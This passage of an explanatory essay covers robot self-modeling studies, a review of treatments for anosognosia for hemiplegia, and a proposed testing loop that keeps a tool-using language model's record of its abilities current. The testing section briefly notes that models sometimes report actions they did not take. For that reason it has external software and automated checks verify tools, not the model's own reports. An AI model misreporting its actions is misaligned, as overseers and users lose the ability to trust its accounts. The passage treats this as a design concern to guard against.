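Later robots learned more detailed models. In *Task-agnostic self-modeling machines*, Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) had a robot arm make about 1,000 random movements and learn from them a model of itself accurate to about four centimetres. When they replaced one part with a deformed one, the arm retrained its model and resumed picking up objects with little loss of performance. In *Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) used cameras to teach an arm what space its body occupied in any position, with an error of about 1% of its workspace. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*,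 Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) needed only brief video of a robot's movements to build a model that could detect damage and help the robot recover from it.

These robots have reliable sensors, and their software automatically uses a mismatch to revise the model. Patients with AHP may lack one or both of these advantages, so giving them more chances to try and fail may not be enough.

### What helps patients

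Treatment matters because patients with AHP tend to stay longer in rehabilitation and have more falls. Kim and colleagues searched for studies published since 2006 and found nine, covering 24 cases. Five describe a single patient each, and none is a randomised trial.

| Treatment | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching oneself on video, 2009 | 1 | Awareness returned at once and lasted |
| Watching oneself on video, 2015 | 2 | Awareness improved |
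| Video feedback during rehabilitation, 2024 | 1 | Dramatic improvement, then a relapse |
| Trying actions and analysing the errors, 2015 | 4 | Awareness improved |
| Inducing a negative emotion, 2014 | 8 | Awareness improved in an experiment |
| Cold or warm water in the ear, 2013 | 1 | Awareness improved |
| Electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex, 2014 | 1 | Temporary improvement with the eyes open |
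| Three treatments for neglect, 2012 | 5 | Temporary response |
| Prism glasses, which shift the view sideways, 2018 | 1 | Neglect improved, AHP did not |

Kim and colleagues conclude that video, like error-based training, tends to produce lasting gains. In the 2009 case, the patient watched a recording of her own failed attempt. Video lets patients see themselves as another person would, after the attempt is over. If AHP disrupts the brain's checks on a movement in progress, a recording may avoid the problem. A false feeling of having moved also can't change the recording.

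The evidence that gains last is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It comes mainly from the patient from 2009 and the four who received error-based training. The review is inconsistent about the 2024 case, describing it as a relapse in one place and a gradual improvement in another. If the patient did relapse, video can fail to produce a lasting revision even when its first effect is dramatic.

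Most patients with AHP recover within weeks anyway, so without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether a patient treated soon after the stroke improved because of the treatment. The four patients who analysed their errors had long-standing AHP, so spontaneous recovery is a less likely explanation for their improvement. A trial that gave similar patients either video feedback or ordinary rehabilitation and tested them again months later would be far more informative than another single case.

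### A testing loop for a software agent

A language model that uses tools could keep its self-model current with a procedure like the robots'. The software around the model would have to run the procedure, because models sometimes generate reports of actions they didn't take.

At the start of a session, the software would read the tool list and test each tool with a request whose result it can check. The tests should use random values, so the model can't pass by making up a plausible answer.

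| Ability | Test | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Multiply two large random numbers | The product matches the software's own calculation |
| Reading files | Read a file containing a random word | The same word comes back |
| Searching the web | Look up a page that changes daily | The result carries today's date |
| Memory between sessions | Store a random word, then ask for it in a new session | The same word comes back |

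The software would then record the time of the test and whether the tool worked, was missing or returned an error. This record would replace the description in the prompt, because adding the new result below an old statement that search is unavailable would leave the model with two conflicting claims. A dated entry such as "search worked at 9:00 on 5 December" is better than "you can search" because the model can tell how old the result is.

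A single failed test is weak evidence that a tool is unavailable. If a working tool fails one call in ten at random, one test will wrongly mark it as broken 10% of the time, while three tests in a row will all fail only 0.1% of the time. Real failures often come in bursts, so the software should space out repeated tests, or the second and third will add little evidence.

The record also becomes outdated between tests. Suppose that a tool changes at random times, *x* times on average between one test and the next, and that any change makes the record wrong until the next test. The share of time for which the record is wrong is then

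1 − (1 − e^(−*x*)) / *x*

For a tool that changes once a month on average, weekly testing leaves the record wrong about 11% of the time. Daily testing reduces this to less than 2%. Many changes leave signs, so the software can do better by testing again whenever the tool list changes, a call fails or the user switches models.

Some tools are unsafe to test directly. Testing a payment tool should not send money, and a tool that deletes files should be tested on disposable copies. If no safe test exists, the software should mark the tool as listed but untested. An agent with hundreds of tools might also test each one only when it needs it.

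A model may use a working tool badly. Software can check in seconds that search returns a page, but learning how often the model finds the right answer by searching takes many finished tasks. Some models already become more cautious when they see their results in a conversation, so an agent could keep a count of successes and failures for each kind of task. The count should come from checks such as automated tests, not from the model's own reports. The software should store the model's version with each result, because the old count describes the previous model once the deployer switches to a new one.
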